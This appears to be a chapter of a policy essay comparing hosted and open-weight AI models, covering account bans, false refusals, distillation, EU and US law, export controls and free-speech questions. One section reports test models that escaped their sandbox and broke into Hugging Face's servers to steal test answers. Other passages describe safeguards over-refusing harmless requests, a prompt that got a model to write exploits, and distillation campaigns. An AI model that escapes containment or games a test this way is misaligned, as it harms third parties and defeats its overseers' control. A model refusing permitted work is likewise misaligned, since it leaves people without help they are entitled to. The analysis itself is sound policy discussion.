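A company that offers a model only through an API can enforce its use restrictions much more easily than one that publishes the weights, even if both forbid the same uses. The publisher has to find the violator, persuade a court that the terms are binding and prove a loss, while the violator keeps using the model. The API provider can close an account on suspicion alone and leave the user to appeal.

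Hosting also reduces the problem of intermediaries. A host can cut off an intermediary whose customers break the rules, even if it has no contract with those customers. This gives intermediaries a reason to police their users, and Anthropic advises them to warn or suspend repeat offenders. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot cut off a distributor who already has the file.

The drawback is that a host suffers little when it bans a user by mistake, since the user has to prove that the ban was wrong. Closing an account also doesn't stop a determined person from opening another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that an influence operation, probably Russian, returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models.

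### What the misuse figures leave out

Anthropic publishes counts of banned accounts every six months:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but this doesn't mean misuse did. The total covers bans for forbidden uses and for breaches of other terms, including the rule against using Claude from unsupported countries. One organisation can also open thousands of fake accounts, so 11.4 million accounts may represent far fewer people.

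Better detection also raises the counts. In early 2025, the only method Anthropic described for finding child sexual abuse material was matching images against known examples. A year later, 2,018 of its 15,079 child-safety reports came from a classifier that can recognise new images.

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3 per cent in 2025 to about 11 per cent in early 2026. Anthropic may have banned more people wrongly, or reviewed appeals more generously. Neither figure is the rate of wrongful bans, because most banned users don't appeal. Fraudsters have little reason to appeal, and some honest users may switch to another service instead.

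Investigations of particular campaigns are more informative but cover few cases. OpenAI (2025) reported disrupting more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including some that ran scams, cyberattacks and covert influence operations. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to analyse them, so the percentage may not hold for other attackers.

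These figures exclude misuse that the host missed. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers eight months of investigations, and only one of its misuse cases, an unauthorised attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved a Fable or Mythos model. Safeguards and restricted access may have kept criminals away from these models, or some misuse may have escaped notice. The figures also can't measure how much harm the bans prevented, since criminals often combine several companies' models and can move to an open-weight one.

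### False refusals

A filter set to catch more dangerous requests will usually also block more harmless ones. Anthropic knowingly blocks some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin against people who try to trick its classifiers, and it made that margin much wider for Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the model launched with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to a weaker model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist triggered the switch by asking "What is protein?"

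In August 2026 Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut these switches by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 still didn't answer questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use it for their research. Harmful requests are hard to distinguish from legitimate ones because legitimate work often involves dangerous substances. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive.

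### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, false refusals hindered an urgent investigation at Hugging Face. An AI system had broken into the company's servers through a malicious dataset and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first sent the records to hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the work because the records contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026), citing a later Hugging Face account, identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

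Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open-weight model, on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using its own servers also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in it, inside the company.

Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI (2026) revealed that its models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on ExploitGym, which measures whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and switched off the filters it uses for customers. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test's answers, and broke in to get them.

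Willison called this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own servers before an attack. It added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Hugging Face is the main distributor of open-weight models, so it benefits from advice to self-host, but the refusals did happen and the advice is sensible.

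Based on later tests, OpenAI believes its ordinary safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Even if that is right, API-only access restricts only customers, and the developer can still remove the filters for its own staff and tests. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. That should help in future, but a company that applies only after an attack begins may have to wait for approval.

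### Surveillance, dependence and research

The logs that help a host detect misuse also expose users' data to the host. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a user, probably linked to the Chinese military, analysing footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu to see whether one person was behaving abnormally. The host could see this surveillance because the data was in the request. But hospitals and law firms may send equally sensitive material, and they have to trust the host not to misuse it.

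Anthropic notes that US authorities can use foreign-intelligence law to request the content of conversations. The company reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security demands in 2024. Anthropic's ID checks create another set of sensitive records, although an outside company, Persona, holds the pictures and Anthropic says it doesn't copy them.

Customers of a hosted model also depend on rules that the host can change. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it planned to secretly give worse answers to people who appeared to be developing leading AI models. After an outcry, it agreed to switch those users openly to a weaker model instead. Customers can also lose access entirely for reasons unrelated to their conduct, as they did when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 that June.

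Filters and unannounced changes also make independent research harder, because a tester can't always tell which model or safeguard produced an answer. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes how the filters disrupted tests of the model. The model's score on one set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18 to 55.56 per cent. Testing without the filters would measure a model the public can't use, but results obtained with them could go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusted a classifier.

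### Copying a model through its answers

Others can copy some of a model's abilities through an API even if its weights are private. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do the same with a hosted model, especially if it also obtains the model's step-by-step reasoning.

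A distilled model, trained on answers saved from another model's API, doesn't inherit the host's filters or bans. According to Anthropic's own research, it can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even if the saved answers hardly mention those subjects, because its general reasoning improves. Blocking questions about viruses may therefore not be enough to stop these abilities from spreading.

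In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of using fake accounts, intermediaries or purchased transcripts to distill Claude. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Alibaba between May and July, sometimes nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It attributed another 23 million to Moonshot over the same months and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks. Moonshot and DeepSeek had also secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, which sent those customers' data to an American company.

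According to Anthropic, OpenAI has also drawn attention to such copying since early 2025, and Google published its own findings in 2026. Anthropic accepts distillation as a legitimate training method but objects to large, covert campaigns that copy a model without permission, typically through fake accounts.

The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the Chinese models gained. Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders can't check its attributions without its logs.

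Hosts can make distillation harder. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the original, blocks suspicious requests, and demands identification from accounts that appear to resell access. But such precautions may just divert the copying to a less protected model. Anthropic says Z.AI tried to copy Fable's hacking ability, gave up because of the safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because their safeguards were weaker.

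### Access between an API and the weights

Some hosts let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights. The customer uploads examples, the host trains a private version on them, and the customer uses that version through the API. The host can inspect the examples and keep its filters on the new version. But Solaiman and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a hosted model's safeguards even when the customer doesn't intend it, so checking only for malicious examples isn't enough.

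Researchers may need other kinds of access. Some APIs provide logits, the scores a model gives to each possible next token, which help researchers measure the model's certainty. A host can also let selected researchers run experiments that need the weights on its own servers, but it then has to decide who qualifies. Solaiman and colleagues warn that choosing only experts in priority fields may exclude people whose contributions nobody foresaw.

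After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI arranged for METR and Redwood Research to assess its models' behavior. They agreed to publish the terms and scope of their work, which will help readers judge how independent it was. But other researchers can't repeat the assessment on the unreleased model, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

For ordinary users, the practical difference between open and closed models is smaller than the difference in what they could do with the weights. Solaiman and colleagues compared two open-weight and two closed models that led a Stanford ranking in early 2025:

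| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum cost of chips to run a copy | $200,000 | $256,000 | Not available | Not available |
| API price per million tokens of input | $5 | Up to $0.27 | $10 | $3 |
| API price per million tokens of output | $16 | $1.10 | $30 | $15 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes, hosted | Yes, hosted |
| Input | Text and code | Text and code | Text, code and images | Text, code and images |

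All four models had a simple website and an API, so people without expensive chips could use any of them in much the same way. Llama cost more than Claude to use through an API, even though Llama's weights were free. Those prices are long out of date, but people who lack the hardware to run an open-weight model still have a reason to use one on someone else's servers.

A company that hosts a model with open weights can filter requests and close accounts, just as OpenAI can. But a user it bans can go to another company that hosts the same weights, perhaps with weaker filters, or rent chips and run the model without any filters. Other companies also sold access to GPT-4 and Claude, but a user whom every provider refused had no lawful way to run a private copy.

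## Laws on misuse and laws on release

Licence terms and account bans work only if a developer or host chooses to enforce them. Governments can act even if a model's developer doesn't care how people use it. They can punish harmful uses, regulate licence terms, or restrict the model's release.

### Punishing the harmful use

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2, 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre in Lyon that filmed its staff and used an open-weight model to judge from their faces who was bored or angry would break the law, even if the model's licence permitted every use. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but not from this ban. Since August 2025, regulators have been able to fine a large company that breaks the ban up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

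Some of Article 5's other bans resemble clauses in StarCoder's licence, such as the ban on exploiting the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people. But unlike a developer suing to enforce its licence, a regulator doesn't have to prove that it owns the weights, that the call centre accepted any terms, or how much it lost.

The Take It Down Act, which became US law on May 19, 2025, takes a similar approach to sexual images made of people without their consent. Anyone who knowingly publishes a realistic fake intimate image of an identifiable adult without consent can go to prison for up to two years if they meant to cause harm or did cause it. The crime is publication, so a man who makes such an image of a colleague with a downloaded model and keeps it to himself does not violate the Act. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have also had to remove these images within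 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Victims can request removal even when nobody knows who posted the image, but they have to find each site that carries it.

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude images from photographs of people. Some of the sites used altered open models. Together, the 16 sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months. The suit relied on California's unfair competition law, which lets government lawyers sue a business for breaking other laws, including those on child sexual abuse material. The city did not need the models' developers to take part. By June 2025 one operator had agreed to pay $100,000 and leave the business, and the city said that ten sites had gone offline or no longer served California.

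The case also shows the limits of this approach. Some of the operators were abroad, and the city could not identify others. Anyone can start a new site with the same weights. The companies that supply services such a site depends on are easier to find than its operators, and California has since made it easier to sue them if they keep supplying those services after receiving evidence of what the site does.

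Offenders abroad can sometimes ignore a penalty. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined the American company Clearview AI €30.5 million, under older privacy law, for building a database of faces from the web. Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and called the decision unenforceable. Foreign states are even harder to penalize. No European regulator can fine the Chinese military for tracking somebody in Chengdu, and the AI Act also exempts military and national-security uses by European governments.

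Punishment also comes after the harm. Courts can still order a site to take down a fake picture, and the threat of prison may deter other offenders. But prosecuting someone who has released a dangerous virus would do little for the people it infects, which is the main argument for laws that apply before harm occurs.

### Laws that depend on licence terms

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, seven months later than first planned. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in California. These companies must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make. The mark records whose system made the file and when.

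Suppose such a company licenses its image generator to a dating app. The contract must require the app's owner to keep the generator capable of adding the mark. If the company learns that the owner has removed this ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the owner must then stop using the generator. The company risks penalties of $5,000 per violation per day, and government lawyers can ask a court to stop the owner if it keeps using the generator. These measures correct one weakness of ordinary use restrictions, under which a developer who has lost no money has little reason to sue.

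The Act works less well for published weights, because a user can switch off the marking on a private machine without the developer knowing. Standard licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 don't require users to keep the marking, so a covered company that wanted to publish its weights would have to add that term, and the resulting licence would probably not count as open source. From January 1, 2027, the Act will also forbid sites that offer weights for download from knowingly offering a generator that doesn't mark its output. This rule is probably more useful, since a public repository is much easier to find than its users. The Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help the bank smeared by machine-written news stories.

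The EU's AI Act instead favours licences that restrict little. Since August 2, 2025, anyone placing a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document how they built and tested it, tell companies that build on it about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use.

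The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain which licences qualify. People must be free to use, change and distribute the model, and the developer can't charge for it. Licences that allow only research use, or that require large companies to get separate permission, don't qualify. Llama 4's limit of 700 million users and Kimi K3's revenue limit therefore disqualify both models. The Commission does allow narrow safety terms that bar uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't discriminate. A ban on writing malware would probably be allowed. StarCoder's ban on disparaging people is more doubtful because it is broad enough to cover accurate journalism.

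The Commission is therefore more lenient than the Open Source Initiative, which accepts no bans on fields of use. The difference has little effect, because the exemption mostly reduces paperwork and developers of the most powerful models can't use it.

### European duties for the largest models

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A common estimate is about six operations per weight for each token of training text:

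operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^25 training operations, nearly four times the threshold. Operation count is a crude measure, since a smaller model trained on better data can be more dangerous than a larger one, but a developer can calculate it before training begins. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

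Developers of such models must notify the Commission, test the models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties still apply if the developer publishes the weights under an open-source licence, although protecting the weights against theft achieves little once anyone can download them. The Act doesn't forbid publication, but a developer that takes the duty to reduce risk seriously has to do most of that work before release.

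The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A recall order would be fully effective for a model available only through a host, but for an open-weight model it would remove the official download and leave existing copies working.

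A developer can also exclude the EU market, as Meta's licence partly does for Llama 4. If the exclusion is clear, the guidelines treat a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU as the model's provider. The provider's duties then fall on a company that didn't train the model and may not know enough about it to test it properly.

### The order against Claude Fable 5

The United States has no comparable licensing system for models. In June 2026, its government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through export controls, which are rules on what companies may send abroad. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released the models, the Commerce Department sent a letter barring any foreign national from using them without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably verify its customers' nationality in real time,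 so it shut off access for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called this the first use of export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a prompt that made Fable 5 identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If those tests are right, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners provided almost no protection, because they could download a substitute.

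Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also wrongly refused more ordinary programming requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and both models returned the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to some future models and to quickly report serious ways around its safeguards. CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

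### Whether using a model exports it

The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence and takes effect without public consultation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users from a few countries, including Russia and China, but applied to nearly every foreigner.

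Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. This covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but it is much less clear that it covers a customer who types a question and reads the answer. The regulations require a "release" of the technology, and the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access alone is not a release. The department has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

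Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to reconstructing source code from a compiled program, which a skilled engineer can sometimes do, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes compiled programs. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower argument, that an answer helping someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not just dangerous answers.

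A legal technology company sued over the order on June 23. Congress may also change the law. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners using controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law didn't cover such use.

### Where export controls can bite

Export law fits model weights better than it fits hosted access, because sending someone the weights transfers the technology itself. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put some closed models' weights on the control list but left out models whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May. Export regulations also have a general exception for published software. An American developer could therefore face controls on weights it kept secret, but might avoid them by publishing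 the weights.

That seems backwards if the aim is to prevent misuse, but there is a practical reason for it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control on publication and argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Governments have several to choose from, and each has its own gap:

| Point of control | What a government can do | What remains out of reach |
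|---|---|---|
| Training | License the sale of chips and the rental of computing power | Models that developers have already trained |
| Weights still in the developer's hands | Require a licence before anyone sends them abroad | Every copy, once the developer has published |
| Hosts and resellers | Forbid them to offer a published model or deal with its developer | People who run their own copy |
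| Government purchasing | Refuse software built on the model | Private customers |

The United States has recently concentrated on training. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports on a Commerce Department rule of November 16 that restricts remote use of advanced American chips. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia and some other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, where the government sees a high risk of diversion, need additional licences.

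The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported early signs that such measures can delay releases. People familiar with Moonshot said the company usually leaves six months between major releases, but could need a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI was already late with its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. One source expected the new rule to delay it further, possibly into 2027. These predictions come from unnamed people, and companies that want the rule relaxed have a reason to describe it as painful. The measure also slows a developer's harmless models as much as its dangerous ones.

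### The proposals against Chinese models

American officials have also tried to restrict Chinese models after publication. In 2025 they considered at least four measures, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). They considered putting several Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, and issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using those developers' models. They also drafted supply-chain rules and discussed an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Other officials stopped all four measures because they feared stifling innovation.

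In June 2026, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). Within weeks of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July, senior officials were discussing sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the makers of Chinese open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Some proposals would have used emergency economic powers to restrict commercial dealings in the models, according to Just Security.

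After technology companies objected, partly in their open letter of July 24, the administration dropped the idea for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described how the administration had meanwhile distinguished open weights, which it supported, from copying by distillation, which it accused Moonshot of doing. In August the administration adopted a framework that lets developers voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release.

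The Decoder reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on national security grounds, though they also stood to gain from weaker Chinese competition. The security argument doesn't depend on who benefits from it, but most of the proposed measures would not have reached the users who pose the risk. The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to a company but doesn't stop them from downloading its models. A listing would mainly have frightened cloud providers and their business customers, with little effect on a criminal who had a copy of Kimi K3.

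Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found no Entity List action against the open-weight developers by mid-October, but described two narrower proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law by then. The China FIREWALL Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software that depends on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would impose a similar ban on the Defense Department, covering ten named developers and any model substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, merging or distillation. The rule on derived models would be hard to apply, since people often relabel models and many publish little about where theirs came from. It might still change which models contractors choose, because a company that sells to the government has much to lose if it gets a model's origin wrong.

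### China's own balance

Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the Chinese government has the power, legal or otherwise, to stop most of these releases and has so far chosen not to use it. Webster disagrees with some observers who read a July speech by President Xi Jinping as a firm commitment to open weights. Xi called for encouraging "open source and openness" in the speech, but his next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. China's rules on generative AI likewise give equal emphasis to development and security.

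Open models have served China well. They have put Chinese technology into companies' products around the world, attracted investors and staff to Chinese start-ups, and undercut the prices of American developers. They also suit firms that are short of chips, because customers who run a model themselves don't use the developer's computing power.

Webster thinks Beijing is unlikely to close its models for fear that dissidents will use them, although outsiders often predict this. Chinese people must verify their identity to use the major online platforms, so a dissident with an uncensored model would still struggle to reach a large audience unnoticed. The models also come with some political restrictions trained in, and running the largest ones at full capacity can take millions of dollars of hardware.

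He finds it more plausible that officials will act if open models start to threaten Chinese computer networks. In August he could cite British and American tests in which Chinese models were well behind American ones at hacking. AISI has since found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on its simulated networks, which weakens that reassurance. Moonshot published the weights anyway. Officials either did not consider this dangerous enough to intervene or thought the benefits were worth the risk.

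### Whether weights are speech

If Congress required a licence to publish weights, developers would probably challenge it under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, starting with the encryption cases of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it, and the State Department refused him permission under export rules. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held that the program's source code was protected speech, because cryptographers use code to express ideas to each other much as mathematicians use equations. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the case ended before the court ruled. But the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

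Export controls on weights might raise the same problem, according to a 2024 submission to the US government led by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group. In its own comments, CDT (2024) said that rules on open models may need tailoring to satisfy the First Amendment. Lawfare has published a stronger version of the argument, which holds that language models model expressive activity and so have a claim to count as "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way of serving it.

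Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects this view. A programmer can read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights, and their main function is to make a computer do something. He argues that people can learn about a model by studying its weights, but that this isn't enough to make distributing them speech. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: taking a padlock apart is the best way to learn how it works, yet selling padlocks isn't speech.

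This argument is convincing for most downloads, since most people want to run the model. It is weaker when researchers publish a small model so that colleagues can study its weights, because that is closer to sharing scientific data. Rozenshtein considers this comparison and responds that weights mostly serve to run a model, even if people also learn from them.

He also accepts that restrictions on weights could violate the rights of users, just as the government can't ban a video game merely because its compiled code isn't speech. In 2024 he thought this would seldom matter, because most people used hosted models and didn't need the weights. The Fable 5 order weakens that argument, because if the government can also switch off a hosted model, a private copy may be a user's only secure way to access it.

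The government can sometimes restrict model weights even if they are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. The government could defend a rule on dangerous models in the same way. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* called the free-speech objection to SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, "quite weak", although its contributors disagreed about the bill itself.

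### Licences as prior restraint

Requiring a licence to publish could also count as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking until an official gives permission. American courts are far more suspicious of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably doesn't protect weights, yet they classify limits on open release or API access as an administrative prior restraint.

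Such a system can be constitutional. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a board whose approval cinemas needed before showing a film, the Supreme Court set out the safeguards a censor must provide. The board had to decide quickly, go to court itself if it wanted to stop a film, and carry the burden of proof there. The panel in Bernstein's case objected to the encryption rules partly because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion and gave applicants no prompt way to reach a judge.

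Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but would build these protections into any licensing system regardless. This is sensible because they would also protect developers from political favouritism. In June 2026, days before the Fable 5 letter arrived, Amodei asked for such protection in an essay arguing that the government should be able to block unacceptably dangerous models. The letter set no test that Anthropic could pass, and it took effect before any judge could consider it. A licensing law would stand a much better chance of being upheld if it named the dangerous abilities, set a deadline for the decision and made the government prove its case in court. Applying such a law would take time, so officials would have to begin their review well before the developer planned to publish.

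## Where ethical limits and security decisions conflict

Kate Downing, the lawyer who identified the gap in flow-down clauses, also objects more broadly to use-restricting licences. She argues that a developer should not make a model public if it is as dangerous as its licence implies, and that the restrictions are excessive if it is less dangerous.

### Testing Downing's dilemma

Her argument works well for catastrophic harms. Suppose a licence forbids using a text model to make biological weapons. The developer should make the same decision about publishing the model with or without that clause. If tests show that the model would give a novice substantial help, the clause doesn't make publication acceptable, because somebody planning mass murder won't obey a licence. The clause adds little if tests show that the model would hardly help.

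Most licence clauses concern lesser harms. StarCoder's licence bans harassment, impersonation and fully automated asylum decisions, and has no clause on weapons. The listed harms can be terrible for the people who suffer them, but societies accept some risk of such harms in exchange for useful tools such as cameras and telephones. A developer can believe that a model will do more good than harm and still want to reduce the harm. An article in The Conversation defends OpenRAIL licences on similar grounds, as one possible part of the answer to AI's dangers.

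Whether the restrictions are excessive depends on their drawbacks and on what the developer would do without them. They make some legitimate users hesitate, such as a reporter with a true story about a corrupt mayor. But licences with these restrictions allowed a wider release by developers who would otherwise have closed access, according to an article from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. This argument for the restrictions is weaker now that Google and DeepSeek publish strong models under ordinary open-source licences.

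Downing's dilemma also leaves out the options between publishing a model and keeping it private, such as hosting and vetted access. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call the division of AI into "open" and "closed" a "dangerous oversimplification". These options don't make a licence on downloadable weights effective, though, because anyone who ignores the licence still has full access.

### When deterring most people is not enough

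An example with invented numbers shows why the type of harm matters. Suppose 1,000 people would each use a published model to harass one victim, and a licence deters 90 per cent of them. The licence then spares 900 people from harassment.

If each of *n* misusers independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^*n*.

| Remaining misusers | Harm that adds up case by case, compared with no licence | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
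|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.996% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |

The licence cuts harassment by 90 per cent but leaves a catastrophe more likely than not. The licence would have to deter 999 of the 1,000 to reduce the chance of catastrophe to 1 per cent.

The expected number of catastrophes still falls by 90 per cent, from ten to one, but this large improvement is little comfort if the first catastrophe kills millions of people. The result also depends on the high risk per person. If each misuser had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the licence would cut the overall chance from about 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, almost exactly in proportion to the number of people deterred.

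That calculation still overstates the licence's effect, because it assumes that the most dangerous people are as easy to deter as everyone else. A commentary in Fortune (2023) argued that people who already ignore human rights law are unlikely to obey a licence. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 could cause a catastrophe, each with a 1 per cent chance of doing so, and none of them cares about licence terms. Even if the licence deterred all the other 990, the chance of a catastrophe would remain 9.6 per cent.

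Withholding the weights would stop those ten people only if they couldn't get an equally useful model elsewhere, so developers estimate marginal risk. But a developer who applied the same standard to harassment could never publish a text model, since somebody will certainly use it to harass someone. Ethics-based limits can be worthwhile even if they often fail, but a security-based decision about a catastrophe has to work nearly every time.

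### Three feared uses

Fake sexual images, automated asylum decisions and help with a pathogen differ in ways that affect every release option.

Making a fake sexual image of a colleague takes the same ability as making a nude of a consenting model. The first is wrong because the colleague hasn't consented, which an image generator can't detect. Victims and prosecutors can often take legal action against a business that sells such images, or a person who posts one under their own name, but not against an anonymous hobbyist. Even one image can do lasting damage to its victim, but preventing nine out of ten still protects many people.

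The harm from an automated asylum decision also depends on the context in which the model is used, not on any rare ability. The responsible agency is identifiable, and applicants can challenge it in court. A single wrong decision can do irreversible harm by sending someone back to be tortured. But the harm accumulates case by case, and a court that finds the practice unlawful can stop it before the next case.

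Help with a pathogen depends on rare knowledge. Police might never identify the attacker, and one failure could be intolerable.

| Option | Fake sexual images | Automated asylum decisions | Help with a pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use-restricting licence | Deters businesses and some individuals | May deter a contractor, but an agency can demand other terms | Hardly affects a committed attacker |
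| Testing, then withholding if necessary | Can measure how easily the model makes them, but older models remain available | Finds no special ability to measure | Can show whether the model adds dangerous help |
| Removing the ability | Helps until somebody fine-tunes the model on suitable pictures | Would make the model useless | Works fairly well, except against a well-funded group |
| Staged release or vetted access | Buys time to improve reporting and detection | Lets the developer question an agency about its plans | Keeps the ability available to trusted laboratories |
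| API-only access | Lets the host check images and close accounts | Shows the host the files, but not who makes the decision | Lets the host block answers, along with some legitimate biology |
| Law against the use | Punishes publication and gets pictures taken down | Can require an official to decide, and lets courts enforce it | Mostly comes too late |
| Law on release | Can put duties on sites that distribute image generators | Would have to restrict ordinary text models | Can bind developers who would otherwise publish |

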